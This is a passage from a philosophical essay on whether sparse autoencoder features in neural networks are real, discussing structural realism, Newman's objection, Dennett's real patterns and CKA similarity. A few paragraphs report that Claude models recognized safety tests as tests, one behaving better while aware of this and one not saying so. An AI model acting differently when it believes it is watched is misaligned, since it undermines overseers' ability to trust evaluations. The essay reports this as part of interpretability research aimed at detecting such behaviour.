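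A feature realist can also deny that two different dictionaries conflict, because both could be incomplete lists of real features. If one SAE has a feature for half-angle identities and another doesn't, its absence from the second is no reason to think the feature is an illusion. Modern physics, by contrast, implies that there is no elastic ether. Two dictionaries conflict only if each is supposed to be complete, or if they split up the same activity in incompatible ways, as the two jazz features do.

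Some features do recur across seeds. Many realists responded to Laudan's argument by believing only in the parts of a theory that were essential to its successes, and they expect those parts to survive. A realist about SAE features could similarly believe only in the ones that recur. In Peng and colleagues' seed test, these made up more than half of the dictionary at every width. Recurring features are compatible with the epistemic form, which allows for individual features, but defenders of the ontic form have to explain why so many features recur if there are no individual features.

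The analogy is weakest on the structure that survives. Worrall insisted that more than successful predictions carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell. But when researchers retrain an SAE on a fixed network, the activations are the data, so their geometry cannot change. Two SAEs that rebuilt every activation perfectly would produce reconstructions with a CKA of 1 even if they shared no features. This stability is therefore not a finding about features, and even someone who believes only in what we can observe could accept it. A real counterpart to Fresnel's equation would have to be something that could have changed. This could be a pattern among the features, such as the subspaces they span, or activation geometry after retraining the whole network.

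### An older dispute about comparing networks

Philosophers argued about the geometry of separately trained networks long before SAEs existed. In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. In a space for faces, for example, similar faces are near one another. Critics called this view state-space semantics.

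Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory that a concept's meaning is its position in a space cannot explain how two people could share a concept. Positions are comparable only within one space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. To find out whether they do, we would already need to know when two meanings are the same, which the theory was supposed to explain. Two brains or networks may not even have the same number of dimensions. Their objection is a more general version of the reason we can't take cosines between directions in separately trained networks.

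Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't need to match. They accepted that the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to others, but held that we can compare those relations directly. Their method gives both networks the same $m$ inputs, computes the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and measures the networks' similarity as the correlation between the two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. CKA works in much the same way and ignores the same changes to either space, but uses dot products instead of distances.

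They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways to imitate species with different sense organs:

- "Real" encoding used 12 decimal numbers.
- "Binary" encoding wrote the same 12 numbers as 96 zeros and ones.
- "Gaussian" encoding represented each of the 12 numbers by a bump of activity across five units.
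- "Sequential" encoding gave only the sample's position in the dataset, as three digits.

For each encoding, they trained five networks with different starting weights, each with three hidden units (the units between input and output). In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, but the networks with one or two failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
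|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances between hidden activations correlated only weakly with distances between the inputs (on average 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the hidden layers were not just copying their inputs. The agreement across starting weights and sizes is therefore good evidence that these networks arrived at similar arrangements.

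The evidence across encodings is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of almost 1 before any training, so the agreement between the trained networks is unsurprising. The binary case is more informative because the correlation rose from about 0.6 between inputs to more than 0.8 between hidden layers. Laakso and Cottrell thought the 0.3 correlation was probably due to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which by itself pushes samples of the same color together. A longer version of the work appeared in 2000, and Churchland presented the method as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

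Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness or color. Even a perfect method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes wouldn't show that the matched states mean the same thing. They also doubted that matched states would have the same effects. Suppose a pattern in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee. In a larger brain that contains the same neurons with the same connections to one another, that pattern may do something else or nothing.

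They also objected to similarity itself, because things are similar in some particular respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, and an animal that judges by overall resemblance could miss the tiger. Similarly, a CKA of 0.9 doesn't show where the remaining difference lies, so two networks could have nearly the same geometry and still differ on the few inputs that matter for safety.

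According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, Churchland could answer the objection that different networks are incomparable, but it is doubtful whether similarity can support a traditional theory of meaning. The entry also describes Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that if everything a person knows about grandmothers shapes that person's concept of a grandmother, then two people's activations for the concept should be far apart, because their grandmothers have different names, faces and characters.

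Structural realists about networks can concede most of this, since they can claim that an arrangement is real without claiming that it determines what anything means. But they cannot then assume that similar geometry implies similar content or computation. Representational similarity analysis, a method in neuroscience, also compares tables of similarities between inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some of its contradictory findings to incorrect inferences from similar geometry to similar mechanisms.

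### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Russell that still troubles structural realists. Suppose all we know about four hidden objects is that some relation links them in a ring, so that each has exactly two neighbors. Any four coins also form a ring if we put them in some order and define a relation that holds between adjacent coins in that order and between the last coin and the first. In standard logic, a relation is a set of pairs, and every set of pairs exists. The claim that some relation arranges the four objects in a ring is therefore true of any four things, and we learn from it only how many objects there are.

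The objection also applies to a more careful statement of the view, which uses a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Let a theory be $\Pi(O_1,\dots,O_n;\,T_1,\dots,T_m)$, where the $O$s are terms for observable things and the $T$s are terms for hidden ones. Its Ramsey sentence replaces the hidden terms with variables:

$$\exists t_1,\dots,t_m\; \Pi(O_1,\dots,O_n;\,t_1,\dots,t_m).$$

The Ramsey sentence of a theory of electrons is the claim that something behaves as the theory describes and has the observable effects it predicts. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are enough objects. Believing only in the structure would then mean believing little more than the theory's predictions.

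Some defenders, such as Worrall and Elie Zahar, agree that the Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content but think this is enough for a kind of realism. *Is Structure Not Enough? (2022)* argues that Newman has not shown structural claims to be uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

Others deny that an arbitrary set of pairs is enough. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest that only natural or causally significant relations should count. Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to enter into particular relations. An arbitrary ordering of coins has no basis in such properties. Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. Ladyman and Ross's modal view of structure allows them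 to reject the premise that a relation is only a set of pairs. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism.

Newman's objection, in its original form, does not apply to measured distances between activations. A researcher who reports that the activation for "cat" is closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "bridge" has specified both the relation and the inputs, so the claim is not purely structural and could be false. The claim is also about something observable, since anyone with access to the network can read off every activation. But Newman's objection is about things we cannot observe, and the dispute about networks is over features rather than activations.

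A version of Newman's objection returns when we ask which distances matter. If we count only what survives every invertible linear change as real, because the next layer can undo any such change, we face a problem that Kornblith and colleagues raised for similarity measures. When there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, all full-rank sets of activations would have the same structure, and we could discover only the number of inputs.

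CKA avoids the problem by treating a stretch of some directions relative to others as a real difference. The causal replies to Newman suggest testing whether this is justified by finding out which differences in geometry affect what the network does. Csiszárik and colleagues showed, by joining networks, that CKA doesn't always track these differences. The modal reply suggests another test. A claim about modal structure should predict the distances for new inputs and the effects of changing an activation, whereas a CKA score describes one finite set of inputs.

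### Structural realism in machine learning

Few machine learning researchers describe their views in these terms. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to find out which positions they hold implicitly. Culcu distinguishes four:

- For structural realists, structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them.
- For structural idealists, people construct structures to organize and predict experience.
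- For eliminative structuralists, only structures exist and individual entities are nodes within them.
- For non-eliminative structuralists, entities exist but their position in a structure defines them.

Culcu classifies a paper by whether it treats units such as neurons as existing in their own right, and whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed. If the paper treats structure as discovered, Culcu also asks whether it takes that structure to be an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Of five papers, Culcu classified three as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as structural realist.

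Culcu concludes from this that machine learning has "overwhelmingly" adopted a pragmatic outlook, but five papers are far too few to support that. One person did all the coding, and chose the papers partly because they were understandable without specialist knowledge. They date from 2016 to 2020, and their subjects include interpretability in general, ontology reasoning and explainable reinforcement learning, but not SAEs or activation geometry. Culcu counts Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* among the three idealist papers partly because Lipton says that interpretations should serve human objectives, but one could agree with him and still think that networks have a definite structure. Culcu also suggests a test, which is more useful. If networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them.

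Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, defends structural realism explicitly. Lopez-Paz, who works at Meta, argues that what we should want machines to learn is the relations and mechanisms that stay the same across different environments, and not just whatever is probable in the training data. The essay draws on Poincaré, Worrall and Ernst Cassirer, and illustrates the idea with a small example. In every environment, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

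$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

$X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have a standard deviation of $e$, which differs between environments, while the noise in $X_2$ always has a standard deviation of 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. For $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is $e^2/(e^2+\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.67 for $e = 1$ and 0.95 for $e = 3$. Only the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is invariant, and it is also the causal one. Lopez-Paz concedes that attempts to train networks to find such relations have shown limited benefits over ordinary training.

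The essay is about what networks learn about the world, but its criterion also applies to SAEs if we treat seeds, widths and training methods as environments. It then doesn't favor structure over individual features, because each feature that persisted in all of Peng and colleagues' larger SAEs has as good a claim to be objective as a recurring subspace. Fewer features might persist if the test included more kinds of change. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no general recipe for choosing which changes to include, and follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in thinking that scientists have to work this out as they go.

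## The case for features as useful or perspective-bound descriptions

Feature realists and structural realists both look for something that stays the same when researchers change the seed or the method. Others accept that descriptions of a network will vary. They hold either the pragmatic reading, which judges features only by their usefulness, or the perspectival reading, which takes features to be real relative to a method. One can hold the pragmatic reading without the perspectival one, just as one can find income brackets useful for collecting tax without thinking that the tax office discovered them.

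### Features as useful categories

Paulo and Belrose concluded from their own seed experiments that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of what the model truly uses. They see finding features as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which one can then divide further.

Features that turn up under only one seed can still be useful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its closest match in an SAE trained with another seed responded to fragments of longer words instead. Someone studying how the model handles legal text could use the first feature even though the other run missed it.

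Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a more general case against the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists explain things at many levels. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in an explanation of behavior, but it can also be explained in terms of ion channels opening and closing. Neither explanation is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on what the biologist wants to know. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well they mirror a network's "real" structure.

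The comparison with biology fits SAEs of different widths better than SAEs that differ only in seed. If a wide SAE splits a narrow SAE's music feature into features for jazz and opera, the two dictionaries describe the same activity at different levels. But two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same layer with different seeds, describe the activity at the same level. Biologists who accept many levels of explanation would still be troubled if two equally careful surveys of one cell found different ion channels.

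A pragmatist judges SAE features only by whether they serve the task, and different tasks may call for different dictionaries. Because the pragmatist makes no prediction about whether two SAEs will agree, disagreement between seeds can't refute this view. It supports the view only indirectly, by making the search for a single correct list of features look less promising.

### Features relative to a method

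The perspectival reading comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere, whose main example was color. According to the National Humanities Center's *Scientific Perspectivism*, Giere argued that colors result from an interaction between aspects of the world and the human visual system, and do not exist in objects. He extended this view to scientific instruments. Scientists can say that the world seems to be roughly a certain way according to a reliable instrument or a well-confirmed theory, but on his view they can't drop that qualification and claim a complete and literally correct picture.

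Perspectivism is still a form of realism. *Perspectival instruments* describes its defenders as holding that the world is independent of our minds and that we always know it from some standpoint. A perspectival claim based on an SAE might be, "According to a TopK SAE with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, this layer has roughly these features."

Perspectivists should expect two things that pragmatists need not. First, differences between dictionaries should follow from differences between methods, such as whether an SAE must use the same number of features for every input. Second, we should be able to translate between dictionaries. Dogs have two kinds of cone cells and most people have three, so we can work out which colors a dog will confuse. Someone who understands two SAE methods should likewise be able to explain why one merges features that the other separates.

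Realists object that an instrument's limited view doesn't make the facts perspectival. For example, charged bodies exert forces on one another however we detect them. Massimi (2012) replies in *Scientific perspectivism* that arguments for perspective-free knowledge tend to involve epistemic bootstrapping, which roughly means using an instrument's results to establish that the instrument is trustworthy. A researcher could easily make this mistake with SAEs by seeing that an SAE's features make sense and concluding that SAEs find the network's real features, although nothing except the SAE suggests that the network has them.

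A recent dispute shows how perspectivists and realists would treat two competing methods. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. The last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements in architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models are also sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, contrary to the common view that single neurons are a poor unit of analysis.

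A perspectivist could accept both neurons and SAE features as descriptions of the same layer. Cammarata takes a more realist position and treats a network's own mechanisms as its building blocks. Neurons also have a practical advantage, since they don't change when someone retrains an SAE. But they stay the same only because the network is fixed, as does its activation geometry, so their stability doesn't show that they are the right units.

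### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position between realism and the view that our descriptions are merely useful. The essay is about whether people really have beliefs, but it starts with a simpler case, a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture looks like a bar code, except that random noise has changed some of the dots.

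Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, it is shorter to send "bar code" and a list of exceptions. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody can find it. If noise flips each dot with probability $q$, the description takes about

$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

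bits, plus a few to state the pattern. That is about 73 bits for 1 percent noise and 730 bits for 25 percent. At 50 percent it is the full 900, and the pattern is gone.

SAEs can pass a similar test. Suppose an activation has 768 numbers and we store each with 8 bits, for a total of 6,144 bits. If an SAE has 32,768 features and 32 are active, specifying which ones takes about 362 bits, and storing their strengths takes another 256. The sparse code is therefore about a tenth as long, although it rebuilds the activation only approximately. The dictionary itself has about 25 million numbers, but it adds a negligible amount of storage per activation if we use it for a billion activations.

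The criterion also excludes an infinitely wide SAE with a separate direction for every activation, because its dictionary would be as long as the data. Dennett makes the same point by noting that a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names that are 900 bits long.

However, more than one pattern can meet the criterion. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated pattern that produces fewer errors. Both get rich, so neither pattern is an illusion. Which is better depends on how costly errors are and how much effort the calculations take. Researchers face a similar choice between a small SAE and a large one.

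Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Perspectivists hope for this kind of translation between descriptions. Dennett objected that two interpretations could be equally reliable over the long run and still make different predictions in crucial cases. In his example, Brown predicts that a woman named Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Whoever is wrong can treat the case as noise, as both do with their other errors. Dennett concluded that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same data.

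This possibility is uncomfortable for AI safety because two dictionaries could be equally good on average but support different conclusions about whether a model is being deceptive in one important conversation. Dennett admits that a closer look at the physical details would reveal what Ella was about to do. Researchers can likewise run a network and see exactly what it will output, but the output may not settle whether the model was being deceptive.

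Philosophers still disagree about the link between compression and reality. Martínez and a coauthor accept the link, but derive their criterion for what is real from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's picture of simple, high-level models as compressed versions of detailed data.

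### Why two seeds are not two perspectives

Features that change with the seed are a problem for the perspectival reading. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with the same architecture and loss on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Those weights are not an assumption about the network being studied, so a difference in perspective cannot explain why the SAEs learned different features, and we would instead suspect a fault in the SAEs.

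Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected the local optima of the loss to share more features. A realist could add that some optima are worse than others, and that training searches imperfectly for the best one.

A perspectivist can reply that the perspective is the method as a whole, not a single run. The method leaves some choices open, and the seed settles them arbitrarily. Similarly, a cylindrical projection of the Earth doesn't determine whether the map's edges run through the Pacific or the Atlantic. A map with either choice shows the real Earth, and it is easy to turn one into the other. The two jazz features discussed earlier can also be converted into each other, since one jazz direction is the other minus some amount of the music direction.

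I think this is the best reply available, but perspectivists who give it must also accept that dictionaries from different seeds are translations of each other.

A test of whether one SAE's features translate into another's has to be strict, because two kinds of translation would usually work even if the dictionaries had no features in common. First, a dictionary of 32,768 directions normally spans all 768 dimensions, so any direction can be written as a combination of them. Second, if both SAEs reconstruct well, one can decode the first SAE's sparse code into an activation and feed that to the second SAE's encoder. A meaningful translation would express each feature of one SAE through a few features of the other and predict when that feature is active on new inputs.

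If a feature fails this test and doesn't recur in other runs, perspectivists have little reason to call it real. They can treat it as noise from the instrument and make claims only about what most runs support. Dennett's view is more permissive, because it allows two dictionaries to both describe real patterns even if they share the same assumptions, as long as both compress and predict. A pragmatist can justify the legal-citation feature by its usefulness alone.

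### The pragmatic attitude in practice

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with work that describes models at different levels of abstraction. This is partly because researchers increasingly need to find out why models misbehave, and partly because newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch fewer problems by reading it.

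Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Lewis Smith and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. They regret judging SAEs mainly by reconstruction and sparsity. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. Results on making models unlearn information were also poor, so SAE features can fail by the pragmatic standard too.

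Their main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. This success doesn't depend on a complete list of features, and the direction was useful whether or not it was one of the model's basic units.

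Some newer tools don't use feature dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

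This is all compatible with feature realism. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with enough time and investment. A researcher could believe that a network has a definite set of features, consider the full list out of reach for now, and choose the same projects.

### Why are useful features useful?

Realists object that usefulness itself needs an explanation, which is a smaller-scale version of the no-miracles argument. Dennett concedes that we sometimes explain a description's success by its correspondence to what it describes. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the depths and hazards. Likewise, if subtracting a direction reliably changes how a model behaves, something about the model must explain why.

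In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop a realist answer. They argue that networks which generalize contain structure that researchers can extract, and that an explanation can match this structure more or less closely. On their account, an explanation must predict the right outputs, and its intermediate steps must closely match the network's activations at each layer. They also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, though they don't assume that its parts are directions of the kind SAEs are designed to find.

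The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks usefulness is all there is to say, but it doesn't establish feature realism. A nautical chart can usefully show depth with contour lines even though there are no lines on the seabed. Dennett also shows that clear patterns can arise without an equally clear process behind them. One of the bar codes in his essay starts as dots scattered around five positions, and a simple rule then repeatedly changes small groups of dots to the color of their majority. Sharp edges appear, although no step specifies where. A useful feature could similarly reflect the combined effect of many small computations and have no single counterpart in the network.

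Pragmatists still need to explain why a feature works, because a safety monitor has to work on cases that nobody has tested. The SAE classifiers that did poorly on unfamiliar data illustrate why a good record on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a monitor will work on new ones.

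## What feature matching and geometric similarity can each detect

Studies that find unstable features and studies that find stable geometry usually vary different things. In a seed study, researchers train several SAEs on the activations of one fixed network. Most CKA studies instead compare separate networks, such as two that started from different random weights. There are four possible comparisons:

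| | Features | Activation geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained SAE | Only some features match | Identical, because the activations are the same |
| Different networks | Only some features match | CKA is often high |

The popular contrast compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, so both the networks and the kind of measurement differ. In the top row, the geometry cannot vary, so a structural comparison within one network needs something that retraining the autoencoder can change, such as the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues compare across seeds.

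The bottom row would make a better contrast, but it needs another way to match features, because directions in separate networks are not comparable. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) studied four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. They matched features by how closely their activation strengths correlated on the same text, and found that separately trained SAEs agreed only in part. They then trained one dictionary for all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Correlations were 1.8 times as high as with the separately trained SAEs, and the shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as dedicated SAEs. Training partly forced this agreement, since each model's sparse code also had to reconstruct the other models' activations. Still, matching separately trained SAEs understates how well one set of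 features can describe several networks.

### Three ways for features to be similar

Matching features by activity can give different results from matching them by direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare features by direction, by activity across inputs, and by how removing them changes the model's output. They prove that direction similarity can be 1 while activity similarity is 0, and vice versa, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly.

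If two SAEs each use one feature for percent signs in news and another with the same direction for percent signs in science, the first SAE's news feature can have the same direction as the second's science feature, even though the two are never active together. Two features can also have the same activity but directions at right angles, if they always occur together at equal strength.

Features can also be compared by their effect on the output. If everything after the layer is linear, the similarity of two features' effects equals the similarity of their activity times the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Two features whose directions are at right angles in the original layer can therefore have the same effect.

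A yes-or-no match also hides partial overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches the activity of two dictionaries with the least total mismatch and can split one feature's activity among several counterparts. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one feature responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 percent of its activity went to a single feature of another seed's SAE, but this made up only 54.76 percent of that feature's activity, so the second feature was broader.

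### Example 1: the same activations in rotated axes

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three inputs produce the activations (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). We can describe the same activations along three new axes, the rows of

$$Q = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so this is only a rotation. In the new axes, the activations are (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2). If $X$ has the old coordinates as its rows, the new coordinates are $XQ^{\top}$, and their Gram matrix is

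$$(XQ^{\top})(XQ^{\top})^{\top} = XQ^{\top}QX^{\top} = XX^{\top}.$$

CKA depends only on the Gram matrices, so it is exactly 1 for any inputs. But the cosine between an old axis and a new one is an entry of $Q$, either 2/3 or −1/3. No pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual standard the two sets of axes have no features in common.

Both results can hold because of how CKA is computed. Kornblith and colleagues point out that its numerator equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of one activation matrix and every column of the other. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, each new axis contributes an amount proportional to (2/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 1. An axis with one perfect counterpart would contribute the same amount, since 1² + 0² + 0² is also 1. CKA sums over all pairs, so it doesn't matter whether the resemblance is concentrated in one pair or spread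 over three.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated. The order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary, so reordering them shouldn't change a useful measure, and it can't change one that is unaffected by all rotations and reflections. They also note that if the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the activations that a network trains on doesn't change the distribution of training runs.

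But sparsity can favor one set of axes. The next table shows the activation (3, 0, 0) in both sets of axes. The other two activations give the same totals and errors.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −1 |
| Sum of absolute values, as in an L1 penalty | 3 | 5 |
| Squared error with only one active feature | 0 | 5 |
| Squared error if strengths cannot be negative | 0 | 1 |

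Training an SAE on activations like these should favor the original axes. If the activations were instead spread equally in all directions, no axes would be sparser than any others, but CKA would still be 1. CKA can therefore be high whether or not the activations have preferred directions, so a high CKA is not evidence against feature realism.

Other measures can test for preferred axes. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) tested whether separately trained networks converge on similar axes or only on similar geometry, with arbitrary axes. They took two image classifiers trained from different starting weights, matched their neurons by their responses to the same images, and then gradually rotated one network's axes. The match became steadily worse in both early and late layers, whereas CKA would have stayed constant. Rotation also steadily worsened the match between networks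 with different architectures or different training data.

These were neurons rather than SAE features. Individual neurons matter because many networks apply a ReLU to each one separately, which treats the neurons' axes differently from all others. If we add a fourth input with activation (0, 0, 0) to the example, a ReLU changes nothing in the original axes but replaces each −1 with 0 in the rotated axes. CKA between the two sets of coordinates then falls from 1 to about 0.90.

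Geometry on both sides of such a step can therefore carry information about axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a strong version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose the activations of two networks agree up to a linear map plus a constant shift at two adjacent layers. Then every neuron whose ReLU makes a real difference to the task must have a counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. If the task is so hard that a network needs all its neurons, all of them must match. This theorem may support realism about neurons, but it gives less support to realism about SAE features. SAEs often work on the residual stream, where no ReLU acts on individual coordinates, and a dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons.

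High similarity doesn't reveal a network's mechanism either. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested methods that neuroscientists use to compare artificial networks with brains, but replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. The right architecture had the highest CKA score in the cases they tested, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. With linear regression, a wrong architecture sometimes scored highest, and in one case this would have led a researcher to infer feedback connections in a network that had none.

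### Example 2: the same features in different arrangements

CKA can also be too low. Suppose two networks each represent the same three features in two dimensions, and exactly one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1. The first network places the features' directions 120 degrees apart, like the three colors in the first section. The second places the directions at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. In both networks, taking dot products with the three directions and applying a ReLU recovers the active feature exactly.

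With one input per feature, the activations are

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $X$ already have mean zero, and centering $Y$ subtracts 1/3 from its second column. Then $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2 = 4$, $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F = 3/\sqrt2$ and $\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F = 2\sqrt{10}/3$, so

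$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4}{(3/\sqrt2)(2\sqrt{10}/3)} = \frac{2}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.89.$$

The features are the same, but the first network's three activations form an equilateral triangle and the second's a right-angled one.

A third network has no direction for the second feature. It places inputs with only the first feature at (1, 0), those with only the third at (0, 1), and those with only the second at (0, 0). These points form a right-angled triangle of the same shape as the second network's, so the CKA between those two networks is exactly 1, even though they have different features. The score is this high partly because every input has one active feature. If we add an input with no active features, it drops to 0.89, which is still slightly higher than the 0.88 that the first two networks then get with the same features.

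Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that this is a general problem. Like the atomic theory, their model writes an activation as $Az$, with the features' strengths in $z$ and their directions as the columns of $A$. Let $G = A^{\top}A$ be the table of dot products between these directions. If the strengths have mean zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated, then for two networks $a$ and $b$ with many inputs,

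$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

When both networks have the same features, the score depends only on how each network arranges them. For the first two networks above, the formula gives 0.84 instead of 0.89, because the strengths in the example are never negative and so their average isn't zero.

If two networks represent the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions but choose the directions independently and at random, their expected score is about $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 0.09. The features may still be fully recoverable, since the rough threshold Liu and colleagues use is 66 dimensions when 16 features are active at a time, though the exact constant is unknown. Their simulations closely followed the predicted scores. They also found rank inversion, in which pairs of networks that shared only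 some features scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether comparing recovered features would solve the problem. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 1,024 known features and recover them, then measured similarity by how well a linear regression could predict one network's activations or recovered features from the other's. Predictions from raw activations got worse with compression, while predictions from recovered features stayed nearly perfect as long as the features could be recovered. SAEs, which had to find the features without being given them, closed much of the gap between the two.

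They saw the same pattern in most comparisons of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image models, but this is weaker evidence. They trained the SAEs for each pair of layers jointly, so the sparse code from one layer also had to reconstruct the other layer's activations. The codes also had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Either choice could make the codes better predictors even without superposition.

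Real networks also differ from the random case. With 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the formula for random directions predicts a CKA of about 0.02, but the language models in the first section had a mean of 0.90 between seeds. Either those networks arrange their features in similar ways, or a few strong directions dominate the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on dissimilar arrangements and that real features are correlated. Their result is a good reason not to infer from a low CKA that two networks have different features, but it doesn't explain why CKA is often high.

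Other measures of geometry may be less affected. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, cite this result and expect that two such networks could still agree on which inputs are nearest neighbors, though they leave the question open. With enough dimensions, random directions roughly preserve the distances between sparse feature lists, so groups of inputs that share most of their features should stay together.

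### What a fair test would hold fixed

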